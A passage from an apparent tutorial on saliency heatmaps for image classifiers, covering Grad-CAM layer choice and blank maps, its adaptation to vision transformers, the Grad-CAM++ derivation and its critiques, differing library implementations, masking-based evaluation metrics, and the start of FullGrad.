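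At $\gamma = 1$, anything added equally to both logits cancels, which removes the weakness of single logits; at lower values of $\gamma$, part of that weakness remains. A contrastive target also lets the user choose the competing class, whereas softmax weights all the other classes by their probabilities. The user can therefore ask about a particular mistake, such as why the network preferred "nurse" to "doctor". Readers can interpret the resulting map only if its caption names both classes.

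The target can be any output that has a gradient, not just a class score. It can be, for example, the summed scores of a segmented region. For a captioning network, Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of the whole caption. In one picture, the map marked the pizza and the man that the caption mentioned but not a woman nearby. When they asked a question-answering network about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

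### Which layer to use

Earlier layers have finer grids, and the first layers of VGG-16 have a cell for every pixel. However, maps from earlier layers are less specific to the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps for "tiger cat" at different layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. The best-looking maps usually came from the last convolutional layer, and localization got steadily worse at earlier layers.

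They attribute this to the smaller receptive fields of early layers, which respond to local features rather than whole object parts. Grad-CAM's averaging step probably adds to the problem, because it gives each channel a single weight. A channel in an early layer may detect vertical edges anywhere in the picture. If vertical edges raise the "tiger cat" score on average, the map also marks the edges of the dog and the furniture.

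A ResNet is built from blocks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from neighbouring layers differed little, except at the layers that reduce the grid and alter the number of channels. Maps from any block after the last of these layers could locate both the cat and the dog, but maps from before it did not locate the right animal. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers.

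Skip connections probably explain this. Within a group, each block changes the feature maps only modestly, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and gradients. A layer that reduces the grid replaces all the feature maps with new ones. These comparisons are good evidence that the choice of layer matters, but they rest on a few sample pictures, so they do not establish which layer is best for every network.

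Another advantage of a ResNet's last convolutional output is that averaging the logit gradients there loses no information, because only global average pooling and one linear layer follow it, as in a network built for CAM. Even one block earlier, averaging may lose some. For VGG networks, "the last layer" is ambiguous. Selvaraju and colleagues used the final convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 14×14 cells, whereas Lerma and Lucas made some of their VGG-19 maps at the pooling layer after the final convolution, which has 7×7.

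The grid size also depends on the picture size. A standard ResNet shrinks the width and height of its input 32-fold, so a 224×224 picture gives a 7×7 grid and a 64×64 picture gives a 2×2 grid. Anyone working with small pictures may have to use an earlier layer or enlarge the input, and should then check that the maps still differ between classes.

### Blank and near-uniform maps

Because the final ReLU removes negative values, a map can be blank even when the class score is high. Suppose a factory's classifier has classes for several types of defect and one for "no defect". The "no defect" score might be a bias of 5 minus the average activation of every channel that detects a defect. With no positive channel weights, every cell of the map is zero or negative before the ReLU, so the final map is blank. The score is high because defects are absent, and the map can't show that absence at any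 particular location.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found blank heatmaps in a setting much like this. It covered four types of network, trained to sort 64-pixel-wide maps of semiconductor wafers into eight defect patterns and a class called "None". The all-zero Grad-CAM heatmaps from DenseNet121, a convolutional network, came mostly from the "None" class, but some defective wafers also gave blank heatmaps. For a wafer with a cluster of defects at its centre, a ResNet-18 with added attention modules produced a heatmap that was dark almost everywhere.

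Among the maps that were not blank, the ResNet's had nearly the same blob in the upper left for the sample wafer from each of the nine classes, and DenseNet121's usually had one in a lower corner. When the maps were laid over the wafers, most of the apparent variation between classes came from the wafers showing through. The rank correlation between the heatmaps and the defective pixels averaged 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for DenseNet121. Blacking out pixels in the order given by the heatmap lowered the predicted class's probability no faster, on the whole, than blacking them out at random.

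The audit checked for several possible bugs, confirming that the gradients were not zero, that the maps used the logit rather than the probability, and that each map was for the predicted class. In pilot tests, removing the final ReLU did not materially change the ranking of the networks. The audit concludes that the blank maps come from the gradient signal itself. The ReLU check is weaker than the others because a ranking of averages can stay the same even if individual blank maps gain visible structure.

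The coarse grid may explain part of the result. If the ResNet had the usual 32-fold reduction, its map had only four cells and could show little more than a quadrant. Each cell's receptive field would also cover the whole wafer. The coarse grid does not explain why the same quadrant was highlighted for every class.

Rescaling can hide such problems by making a nearly uniform map look informative. If three cells have a value of 0.500 and the fourth has 0.501, the usual rescaling turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.2% makes the fourth cell bright red. Rescaling also hides how small the values are in a map computed from a class probability. For the adversarial "airliner" picture, the gradient of the "tiger cat" probability would contain a factor of about 10⁻¹⁶.

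It helps to save the map's smallest and largest values before the ReLU and the rescaling. If the largest value is negative, the ReLU has erased a real pattern, which will be visible in the signed map from before the ReLU. If both values are close to zero, the activations or the gradients are tiny, and a different target or layer may help. Comparing maps for several unrelated pictures can reveal a blob that stays in the same place, which is easy to miss in a single overlay.

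### From patches to a grid in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. The standard model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 14×14 = 196 patch tokens, each with 768 numbers. The model adds position information to each patch token and includes one extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Twelve blocks then process all 197 tokens. In each block, an attention step updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and a small feedforward network processes each token separately. After the last block, a linear layer computes the logits from the class token alone.

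Grad-CAM needs a grid with channels, which the software has to build from the tokens:

1. Save the tokens at some point in the network, as a table of 197 rows and 768 columns.
2. Remove the class token's row, which leaves 196 rows.
3. Arrange these rows in the order of the patches, from left to right and top to bottom. Patch 30, for example, goes in the third row and second column.
4. Treat each of the 768 columns as a channel with 14×14 cells.
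5. Calculate the channel weights from the gradients, add up the weighted channels, apply the ReLU and enlarge the result as usual.

The transformer's heatmap has the same shape as a Grad-CAM map from VGG-16, but a cell's position is a weaker guide to where its evidence came from, because attention has mixed information from the whole picture into every token. Token values can also be negative, unlike activations that have passed through a ReLU, so a cell can be bright because a negative weight multiplied a negative value.

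Grad-CAM gives a blank map if the backward pass stops at the output of the transformer's last block. The classifier reads only the class token, and no later layer mixes the tokens, so changing a patch token at this point cannot change any logit. The gradient at each of the 196 patch tokens is therefore exactly zero, and averaging these gradients gives every channel a weight of zero.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six points within each block where people extract values for these maps. The last column of the table follows from the order of the steps and shows what happens in the final block of a model that classifies from the class token alone.

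| Extraction point | What it contains | Gradient for patches in the final block |
|---|---|---|
| After the first normalization | Rescaled tokens about to enter the attention step | Generally nonzero |
| Attention matrix | The weight each token gives to every other token | Nonzero only for the class token's weights |
| Output of each attention head | Tokens after mixing, from one of several parallel attention steps | Zero |
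| After the second normalization | Rescaled tokens about to enter the feedforward network | Zero |
| Output of the feedforward network | The change it makes to each token | Zero |
| Output of the block | Tokens passed on to the next block or the classifier | Zero |

The first of these points is a common choice, and the pytorch-grad-cam library uses it. In the final block, it is the last place where the patch tokens can still affect the logits, because the class token attends to them for the last time in the step that follows. The tokens at this point have not yet gone through the current block's attention step, but in the final block of ViT-B/16 they have already gone through eleven earlier ones. Wall and colleagues' caution that the tokens do not yet reflect relationships between patches therefore applies only to the current block's attention.

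Another way to avoid a blank map is to take the channel weights from the class token's gradient instead of the average of the patch tokens' gradients. At the output of the final block, this produces a visible map, but it multiplies those weights by patch tokens that have no effect on the score. The map therefore shows how closely each patch token matches the direction in which changing the class token would raise the class score, not what the network used to compute that score.

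Attention-based versions use the attention matrix as the feature map. They take the row of weights from the class token to the patches, with one channel for each attention head. Many multiply each attention weight by its own gradient, without Grad-CAM's averaging step. Models that combine images and text can produce a separate map for each word, because each word has its own row of weights over the patches. The outputs after that attention step correspond to words, so they have no spatial layout.

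Wall and colleagues compared these options on a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Blocks in the middle of the network often gave more plausible maps than the final block. Twelve blocks, six extraction points and two ways of calculating the weights already give 144 maps for one picture and one class. A researcher could pick the most convincing one, but how plausible a map looks is a poor guide to how faithful it is to the model.

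The wafer audit also tried Grad-CAM on the last block of a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. It blacked out pixels in the order given by each map and averaged the predicted class's probability as pixels were removed, so a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 and a random order scored 0.480. Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the blocks together and uses no gradients, scored 0.221.

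This is weak evidence against Grad-CAM on transformers in general. If the audit took its gradients at the output of the last block, the maps were necessarily blank, so they ranked pixels arbitrarily. The ViT-Tiny example in the audit is indeed blank. Attention Rollout's advantage also depended on the test. When the audit blurred pixels instead of blacking them out, Rollout scored 0.693, worse than the 0.559 for Grad-CAM on the ResNet.

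Swin, another transformer in the audit, does not have this problem. It keeps its tokens in a grid that shrinks from stage to stage, and its classifier averages the tokens of the final stage. Every cell can therefore affect the score, and Grad-CAM applies much as it does to a convolutional network. On the wafers, Grad-CAM with Swin scored 0.440, slightly better than the 0.475 for a random order, with a final grid of only 2×2 cells.

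### What 175 papers reported

Wall and colleagues also examined how researchers describe these maps. They searched for papers from 2021 onward in two collections of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*, and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a vision transformer. The table shows what each paper cited to support its use of the method.

| Basis for using the method on a transformer | Papers | Share |
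|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own justification, or earlier work that it said it followed | 26 | 15% |
| Work on transformers, without saying whether it used that work's method | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each introduced a distinct adaptation. The other 13 used one of these, and eight of them chose the version from ALBEF, a model that combines pictures and text. There is no standard version, so a method reported to beat "Grad-CAM" on a transformer has beaten only one of several methods with that name.

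These figures measure documentation and do not show that any of the maps were wrong. A paper that cites only the software may still be reproducible if it names the version and the layer. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a larger method, for example to guide segmentation, so an undocumented choice could affect those papers' results.

Wall and colleagues recommend reporting the extraction point, the target, how the class token was treated, how gradients and attention heads were combined, and how tokens were turned into a picture. Most of this fits in a caption, such as "Grad-CAM for the 'terrier' logit in ViT-B/16, block 12, after the first normalization; class token removed; gradients averaged over 196 patches; largest value before rescaling 0.8."

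## Weighting gradients cell by cell with Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM's channel weight is a mean over the whole grid, so a channel that responds to one small object gets a small weight even if that object matters a lot. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM++ in 2018 to correct this. They wanted the heatmap to mark every instance of a class in a picture, and to cover a whole object when different channels detect different parts of it.

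### How small regions fade

The Grad-CAM++ paper uses the example of an imaginary classifier that decides whether an object is present. Its last convolutional layer has three feature maps of 80 cells each. Each map's activation and gradient are both 1 in the cells where it detects its pattern and 0 elsewhere. The first map is active in 15 cells, the second in 4 and the third in 2.

Grad-CAM's channel weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. In the heatmap, the first region is 7.5 times as bright as the third, although the same change in any active cell would affect the score equally. If the regions are three dogs seen from different angles, the smallest dog is barely visible in the heatmap.

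Dividing each gradient by the number of active cells in its channel, instead of by 80, fixes this. The coefficients are then 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, so every channel weight becomes 1 and the three regions are equally bright. Grad-CAM++ extends this idea to real networks, where activations and gradients are not just 0 or 1.

### A coefficient for every cell

Grad-CAM++ calculates the channel weight as a weighted sum of positive gradients:

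$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}^{kc} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right).$$

Here $\beta_{ij}^{kc}$ is the coefficient for cell $(i,j)$ of channel $k$, and $Y^c$ is a score for class $c$ that rises with the logit $y^c$. Most papers write $\alpha$ for the coefficients and $w$ for the channel weight. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain mean with a weighted sum and discards negative gradients before adding. In Grad-CAM, negative gradients in one part of a channel can cancel positive ones elsewhere. Discarding them means that one positive gradient is normally enough to give a channel a positive weight.

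To find the coefficients, Chattopadhay and colleagues start from a property of CAM networks, whose score is a sum of channel weights times total activations:

$$Y^c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}.$$

They substitute the new channel weight into this equation, leave out its ReLU and differentiate both sides with respect to one activation, treating the coefficients as constants. For a single channel, with the labels $k$ and $c$ left out, this gives

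$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b} \beta_{ab} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ab}} + \beta_{ij} \frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}.$$

The second derivative measures how the gradient itself changes as the activation rises. Differentiating again brings in the third derivative:

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} = 2\beta_{ij} \frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + \beta_{ij} \frac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^3} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}.$$

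Only one coefficient remains, so it can be isolated:

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + \dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^3} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}}.$$

This formula breaks down if the score is simply the logit of a ReLU network. Such a logit is piecewise linear, so its second and third derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the fraction becomes 0/0. Chattopadhay and colleagues therefore use the exponential of the logit, $Y^c = e^{y^c}$. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to $A_{ij}$, the first three derivatives of this score are $e^{y}g_{ij}$, $e^{y}g_{ij}^2$ and $e^{y}g_{ij}^3$. The exponential cancels, which leaves

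$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2g_{ij}^2 + g_{ij}^3 \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}}.$$

If the gradient is zero, the coefficient is zero by convention, which doesn't affect the result. Grad-CAM++ needs only the activations and the ordinary gradients, so it takes one backward pass, like Grad-CAM. The notebook *4.3 Grad CAM PP* uses the short form on the right. The gradient in the channel weight still contains the factor $e^{y}$, but every cell of the heatmap shares this factor, so rescaling the heatmap removes it.

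When the activations come from a ReLU, their total is never negative, so the coefficient for a positive gradient lies between 0 and 1/2. It shrinks as the product of the gradient and the channel's total activation grows. In the example with three maps, the products are 15, 4 and 2, so the coefficients are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4 and the channel weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The closed form reduces the imbalance in this example, which motivated it, but the first region is still about 1.8 times as bright as the third, down from 7.5 times.

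### The four-cell example with Grad-CAM++

In the earlier four-cell example, the first channel's activations total 6, and its only nonzero gradient is 4, at the top left. The coefficient there is 1/(2 + 4 × 6) = 1/26, so the channel weight is 4/26, or about 0.15.

The second channel's activations total 4, and its nonzero gradients are −6 at the top left and 2 at the top right. The ReLU removes the −6. The remaining gradient gets a coefficient of 1/(2 + 2 × 4) = 1/10, so the channel weight is 2/10. Leaving out the shared exponential factor, the map is

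$$\frac{4}{26}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{2}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.31 & 0.60 \\ 0.62 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-right cell, which Grad-CAM set to zero, is now almost as bright as the peak. That is an improvement because this cell contributed 6 of the score's 14 points. But the peak is still at the bottom left, where both gradients are zero. The coefficients only affect how the gradients combine into a single weight per channel, which still multiplies that channel's whole feature map.

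Discarding negative gradients also has a drawback. The second channel's mean gradient is −1, so raising the channel by the same small amount everywhere would lower the score, but Grad-CAM++ still gives it a positive weight. In a picture of a cat and a dog, a channel that mostly counts against "cat" could therefore brighten the dog in the "cat" map.

The same thing happens on a network built for CAM, where Grad-CAM before its final ReLU is an exact readout of the score. There, the product in the coefficient's denominator equals the channel's contribution to the logit. Grad-CAM++ gives no weight to channels that count against the class and reduces the weights of the largest contributors the most. Suppose two channels have a mean activation of 1 and CAM weights of 6 and 1. Their Grad-CAM++ weights are 6/8 and 1/3, so the ratio falls from 6 to 2.25.

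### Errors in the derivation

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found several mathematical problems with the coefficients. First, the defining equation does not determine them. Each picture and class gives one equation with a coefficient for every cell of every channel, with eight coefficients in the four-cell example and 100,352 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy the equation, so choosing one set requires further assumptions.

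The derivation reaches a single answer by treating the coefficients as constants during differentiation, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ for $\alpha$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$. The correct answer is $\alpha = x$, and the error comes from ignoring that $\alpha$ changes with $x$.

The first derivative would be wrong even if the coefficients were constant. Changing one activation can change the gradients in other cells and channels, but the derivation includes only the change in that cell's own gradient. The omitted terms matter when the score is exponential, because every gradient then contains the factor $e^{y}$ and so changes whenever the logit does.

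As a result, the coefficients need not satisfy the equation they came from. In the four-cell example, the sum of each channel's weight times its total activation should equal the score, but it comes to (4/26) × 6 + (2/10) × 4 = 1.72 times the score. Lerma and Lucas argue more generally that adding a linear function of the activations to the score changes the equation but not the second or third derivatives, so the procedure returns the same coefficients for both equations, even though those coefficients cannot satisfy both.

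The choice of exponential is also arbitrary. Chattopadhay and colleagues allow any smooth increasing function of the logit, so $e^{\lambda y}$ would be just as legitimate for any positive $\lambda$. The coefficient would then be

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda g_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}}.$$

This can move the peak of the map. With $\lambda = 2$, the channel weights in the four-cell example become 4/50 and 2/18, leaving out shared factors. The top row of the map is then 0.16 and 0.33, and the bottom row is 0.32 and 0.11, so the brightest cell is now at the top right. The derivation gives no reason to choose $\lambda = 1$ over $\lambda = 2$. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem because multiplying the logit by a constant multiplies every cell of its map by the same constant.

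These objections remove the theoretical justification for the coefficients, but a formula with a faulty derivation can still produce useful heatmaps. Grad-CAM++ is best treated as a heuristic and judged by experiments.

### Coefficients close to one half

Lerma and Lucas also measured the coefficients in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. For a sample picture, the product of gradient and total activation mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15. That is small compared with the 2 in the denominator, so most coefficients were between about 0.48 and 0.53. The coefficients also clustered around one half across 10,000 pictures from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers.

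If every coefficient is about one half, the channel weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. Rescaling removes the factor of one half, so Grad-CAM++ becomes nearly the same as Grad-CAM with a ReLU applied to each gradient before averaging. Lerma and Lucas call this simpler method Grad-CAM+. They found it in some software under the name "Grad-CAM", so some published comparisons with Grad-CAM may have used Grad-CAM+ instead.

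The coefficients in the four-cell example, 1/26 and 1/10, are far from one half because its gradients are unrealistically large, which makes the products 24 and 8. A real network spreads the score over many thousands of activations, each with a small gradient. Dividing every gradient in the example by 1,000 changes the products to 0.024 and 0.008 and the coefficients to 0.494 and 0.498. The map then matches Grad-CAM+ almost exactly.

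Small gradients also undo most of the correction Grad-CAM++ was designed to make. In the example with three maps, if the gradient in each active cell is 0.01 instead of 1, the first channel's product is 0.15, at the top of the usual range for the VGG-16 picture. The first region is then about 7.0 times as bright as the third, compared with 7.5 times for Grad-CAM. Small objects may therefore still fade with Grad-CAM++ on networks like VGG-16.

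Across the 10,000 pictures, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. A few were extreme because the denominator is close to zero when the product is close to −2. Lerma and Lucas conclude that the calculation is numerically unstable, but the outliers should not affect the heatmap in this layer. Activations after a ReLU have a total of zero or more, so a product near −2 requires a negative gradient. The formula replaces negative gradients with zero before multiplying by the coefficient. Outliers can affect the heatmap in networks whose activations may be negative.

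### Different maps from different software

Two widely available libraries depart from the published formula. One of them, the TensorFlow library tf_keras_vis, divides the coefficients in each channel by their sum so they add up to 1. In the example with three maps, this step makes every channel weight exactly 1, which happens to restore the original aim.

It also lets negative gradients affect the channel weight, because the sum includes the coefficients of cells whose gradients the ReLU later removes. In the second channel of the four-cell example, the gradient of −6 has a coefficient of −1/22. Including that coefficient lowers the sum from 0.100 to 0.055 and nearly doubles the channel weight. An extreme coefficient could similarly shrink a channel's weight to almost nothing or reverse its sign.

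torchcam, a library for PyTorch, departs further because of an apparent bug. Its code should divide each squared gradient by a denominator, but it divides a temporary copy and never stores the result. The coefficient is therefore just the squared gradient, and the channel weight is the sum of the cubes of the positive gradients. In the example with three maps, the first region is again 7.5 times as bright as the third, as in Grad-CAM. The table compares the resulting maps for the four-cell example, each scaled so that its peak is 1.

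| Method | Channel weights, up to a shared factor | Map (top row; bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, −1 | 0.50, 0; 1, 0 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients | 1, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.38; 1, 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM++, published closed form | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.98; 1, 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ in tf_keras_vis | 4, 3.67 | 0.50, 0.69; 1, 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM++ in torchcam | 64, 8 | 0.50, 0.09; 1, 0.03 |

The brightness of the top-right cell ranges from 0.09 to 0.98 across the three versions of Grad-CAM++. The versions would still differ if the gradients were smaller. The published coefficients would approach one half, but tf_keras_vis would still divide each channel by its own sum, and torchcam would still give the largest gradients most of the weight. Anyone reporting a Grad-CAM++ result should therefore name the library and its version number.

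Another variant, *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019), averages the derivatives over several copies of the picture with random noise added. The paper's evidence is a handful of VGG-16 heatmaps, including one that covers more of a water bird's legs than the other methods' heatmaps do. Its formula for the coefficients has the first derivative in the numerator where Grad-CAM++ has the second. The torchcam version uses the second derivative, so it too differs from the published method.

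### Average drop, increase in confidence and win rate

Chattopadhay and colleagues compared the two methods by using each heatmap as a mask. They rescaled the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, multiplied the picture by it to darken the regions where the heatmap is low, and ran the network on the result. If the regions that stay bright contain the evidence the network uses for the class, the class should keep most of its probability.

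Let $p_i$ be the probability of the class for picture $i$, and $o_i$ its probability after masking. The average drop over $N$ pictures is

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, p_i - o_i)}{p_i}.$$

A lower average drop is better. The increase in confidence is the percentage of pictures for which $o_i$ is greater than $p_i$, so higher is better. The win rate is the percentage of pictures for which one method's mask causes a smaller drop than the other's.

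For example, suppose masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 in one picture and raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 in another. The first picture has a drop of 50%. The second counts as a drop of zero, because gains do not offset losses. The average drop is therefore 25%, and the increase in confidence is 50% because the probability rose in one of the two pictures.

All three measures depend on how much of the picture the mask leaves visible, so a uniformly bright map would score a perfect average drop of zero. They also depend on how the network reacts to darkened pictures, which look unlike its training data.

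### The 2018 results

The main experiments used VGG-16 on ImageNet and on PASCAL VOC 2007, and Grad-CAM++ did better on all but one of the measures.

| Measure | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ | VOC, Grad-CAM | VOC, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 46.56% | 36.84% | 28.54% | 19.53% |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 13.42% | 17.05% | 21.43% | 18.96% |

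Grad-CAM++ also had the smaller drop on 70.7% of the ImageNet pictures and 61.5% of the VOC pictures. Grad-CAM did better only on the increase in confidence on VOC, where masking with its maps raised the class probability more often, by about 2.5 points, even though it caused a larger drop on average. One possible reason is that tighter masks remove more distracting objects but also cut off more of the target.

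Chattopadhay and colleagues also showed 13 people with no background in deep learning pairs of maps for 250 VOC pictures and asked which map better described the object. Each picture was worth one point, split among the options according to the answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. People who saw a difference preferred Grad-CAM++ about two to one, but a third of the points went to neither method. Because the question was about how well a map shows the object, the answers provide evidence about localization but little evidence about faithfulness.

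In an ablation, the same researchers let negative gradients back into the channel weight, and Grad-CAM++ performed significantly worse. Its results on these measures therefore depend on discarding negative gradients. Both versions kept the cell coefficients, however, so the ablation does not test whether the coefficients themselves help.

Lerma and Lucas made that missing comparison between Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++. They used the 4,219 ImageNetV2 pictures for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5. For each picture, they divided the class probability under one method's mask by the probability under the other's, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. They call the result relative performance, and a value above 1 means the first method did better. Unlike average drop, this measure lets increases in probability offset decreases.

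| Comparison | Heatmaps from logits | Heatmaps from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Discarding negative gradients alone accounts for most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage over Grad-CAM. On a logarithmic scale, its share is about 70% when the heatmaps come from logits and about 90% when they come from probabilities. The coefficients add 6% and 1%, respectively.

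The word "equivalent" in the 2022 paper's title fits maps made from probabilities well but is a little strong for those made from logits. The spread across pictures corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.1 in either direction for probabilities and about 1.5 for logits. This is probably because gradients of probabilities are smaller, which keeps the coefficients even closer to one half. The two methods' logit-based maps can therefore differ noticeably for a single picture even when the methods score about the same on average.

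### Small networks where Grad-CAM did better

Three papers report the opposite ranking. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trains a network to recognise hand signs, *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) classifies crop diseases, and *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) identifies trees by their bark. Each paper compares the two heatmap methods on 200 test pictures.

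| Paper | Classes | Network parameters | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Syfullah | 38 hand signs | 298,470 | 53.71% | 97.40% |
| Mandal and colleagues | 12 healthy and diseased crop classes | 290,572 | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Ali and colleagues | 20 tree species | 2.96 million | 6.64% | 35.21% |

Grad-CAM also scored higher on increase in confidence in all three. For hand signs, masking raised the class probability in 15 of the 200 pictures with Grad-CAM and in 1 with Grad-CAM++. For bark, it did so in 72 pictures with Grad-CAM and 20 with Grad-CAM++.

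These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, but the three findings are not independent. Ahmed and Syfullah co-wrote all three papers, and all the networks are small convolutional networks with attention modules, trained from scratch on photographs from Bangladesh. VGG-16, by comparison, has about 138 million parameters. The results show that Grad-CAM++ does not always have the lower average drop, but not which method would do better on a typical modern network.

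Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the difference to the size of the highlighted region. Their Grad-CAM++ maps cover only the fingers, while their Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little of its surroundings. The smaller mask hides parts of the hand that the network uses, so the network's predicted probability collapses. The same explanation could fit the opposite 2018 results if Grad-CAM++ produced the broader maps on VGG-16, as its designers intended. Average drop would then favour whichever method leaves more of the relevant area visible on a given network.

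Area cannot fully explain the hand-sign results, because Grad-CAM also did better on two tests that use only how a map ranks the pixels. In a removal test like the wafer audit's, Grad-CAM scored 0.081 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.110 (lower is better). In the reverse test, which restores pixels in the same order, Grad-CAM scored 0.888 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.774 (higher is better).

The evidence from the other two networks is weaker. For bark, the removal scores were 0.298 and 0.306, a tiny difference compared with the standard deviation of 0.154 in Grad-CAM's scores across pictures. For crops, removing pixels at random lowered the probability faster than removing them in the order given by either map. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of evidence remains after the brightest region is removed.

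The activation function may also have put Grad-CAM++ at a disadvantage. All three networks use Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1 and can produce small negative outputs. The closed form assumes a piecewise linear logit, whose second derivative is zero, and Swish breaks that assumption. If the activations at the chosen layer can be negative, the sum of a channel's activations can be too. A positive gradient can then have a very large or even negative coefficient, and the ReLU on the gradients does not remove it.

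None of the three papers tests this explanation. Ahmed and Syfullah did train a version of their hand-sign network with ReLU instead of Swish, but to measure accuracy, which fell by only about one point. Comparing the two heatmap methods on that version would show how much of the gap comes from the activation function. Adding Grad-CAM+ to the comparison would separate the effect of the coefficients from that of discarding negative gradients.

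## Collecting gradients from every layer with FullGrad

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ build heatmaps from a single layer. In VGG-16 this is usually the last convolutional layer, whose 14×14 grid misses fine detail. Gradients at the input pixels capture that detail but treat each pixel separately. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give the example of a bicycle, which is easy to identify with any one pixel missing but much harder with a whole wheel missing. Their method, FullGrad, adds up maps from the input and every convolutional layer. Filters in later layers respond to larger regions, so the total can reflect a pixel's role in an edge, a texture and an object part, which Srinivas (2019) describes as its importance "at multiple receptive fields".

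A single-layer map also leaves out the bias terms. This matters little in a linear model, where the one bias shifts every output by the same amount. But VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, each with its own bias. The effect of each bias on the score depends on which ReLUs are active, so their combined effect varies with the input.

### Weak dependence and completeness

A pixel can be important because changing it would change the score, or because it accounts for a large part of the score. Srinivas and Fleuret formalize these two ideas as requirements called weak dependence and completeness. They argue that no heatmap with one number per pixel can meet both.

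Weak dependence concerns piecewise linear networks. A ReLU network divides all possible pictures into regions, each with its own pattern of ReLUs that are on or off. Within a region, the score is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ contains the $D$ numbers that make up the picture, $w$ contains $D$ weights and $b$ is a single number. A heatmap has weak dependence if, within each region, it depends only on $w$ and $b$ and not on $x$. The pixel gradient qualifies because it equals $w$.

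Completeness requires a fixed rule that recovers the score of any network from its heatmap and the picture. In the simplest case, the heatmap's values add up to the score. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the FullGrad paper noticed that, under the original definition, the rule could return the network's score without using the heatmap, which would make every heatmap complete. Srinivas and Fleuret then added the condition that the rule must use the heatmap.

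Grad-CAM generally meets neither requirement. Its activations change within a linear region, and its gradient averaging and final ReLU discard information needed to recover the score.

Weak dependence and completeness cannot both hold, because a heatmap has too few numbers to identify a linear piece. A piece has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and the bias. Under weak dependence, the heatmap is calculated from these parameters alone, but it has only $D$ numbers, so two different pieces must share a heatmap. Completeness requires that the score can be calculated from the heatmap and the picture, so both pieces must give the same score for every picture in the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are the same function, which is a contradiction.

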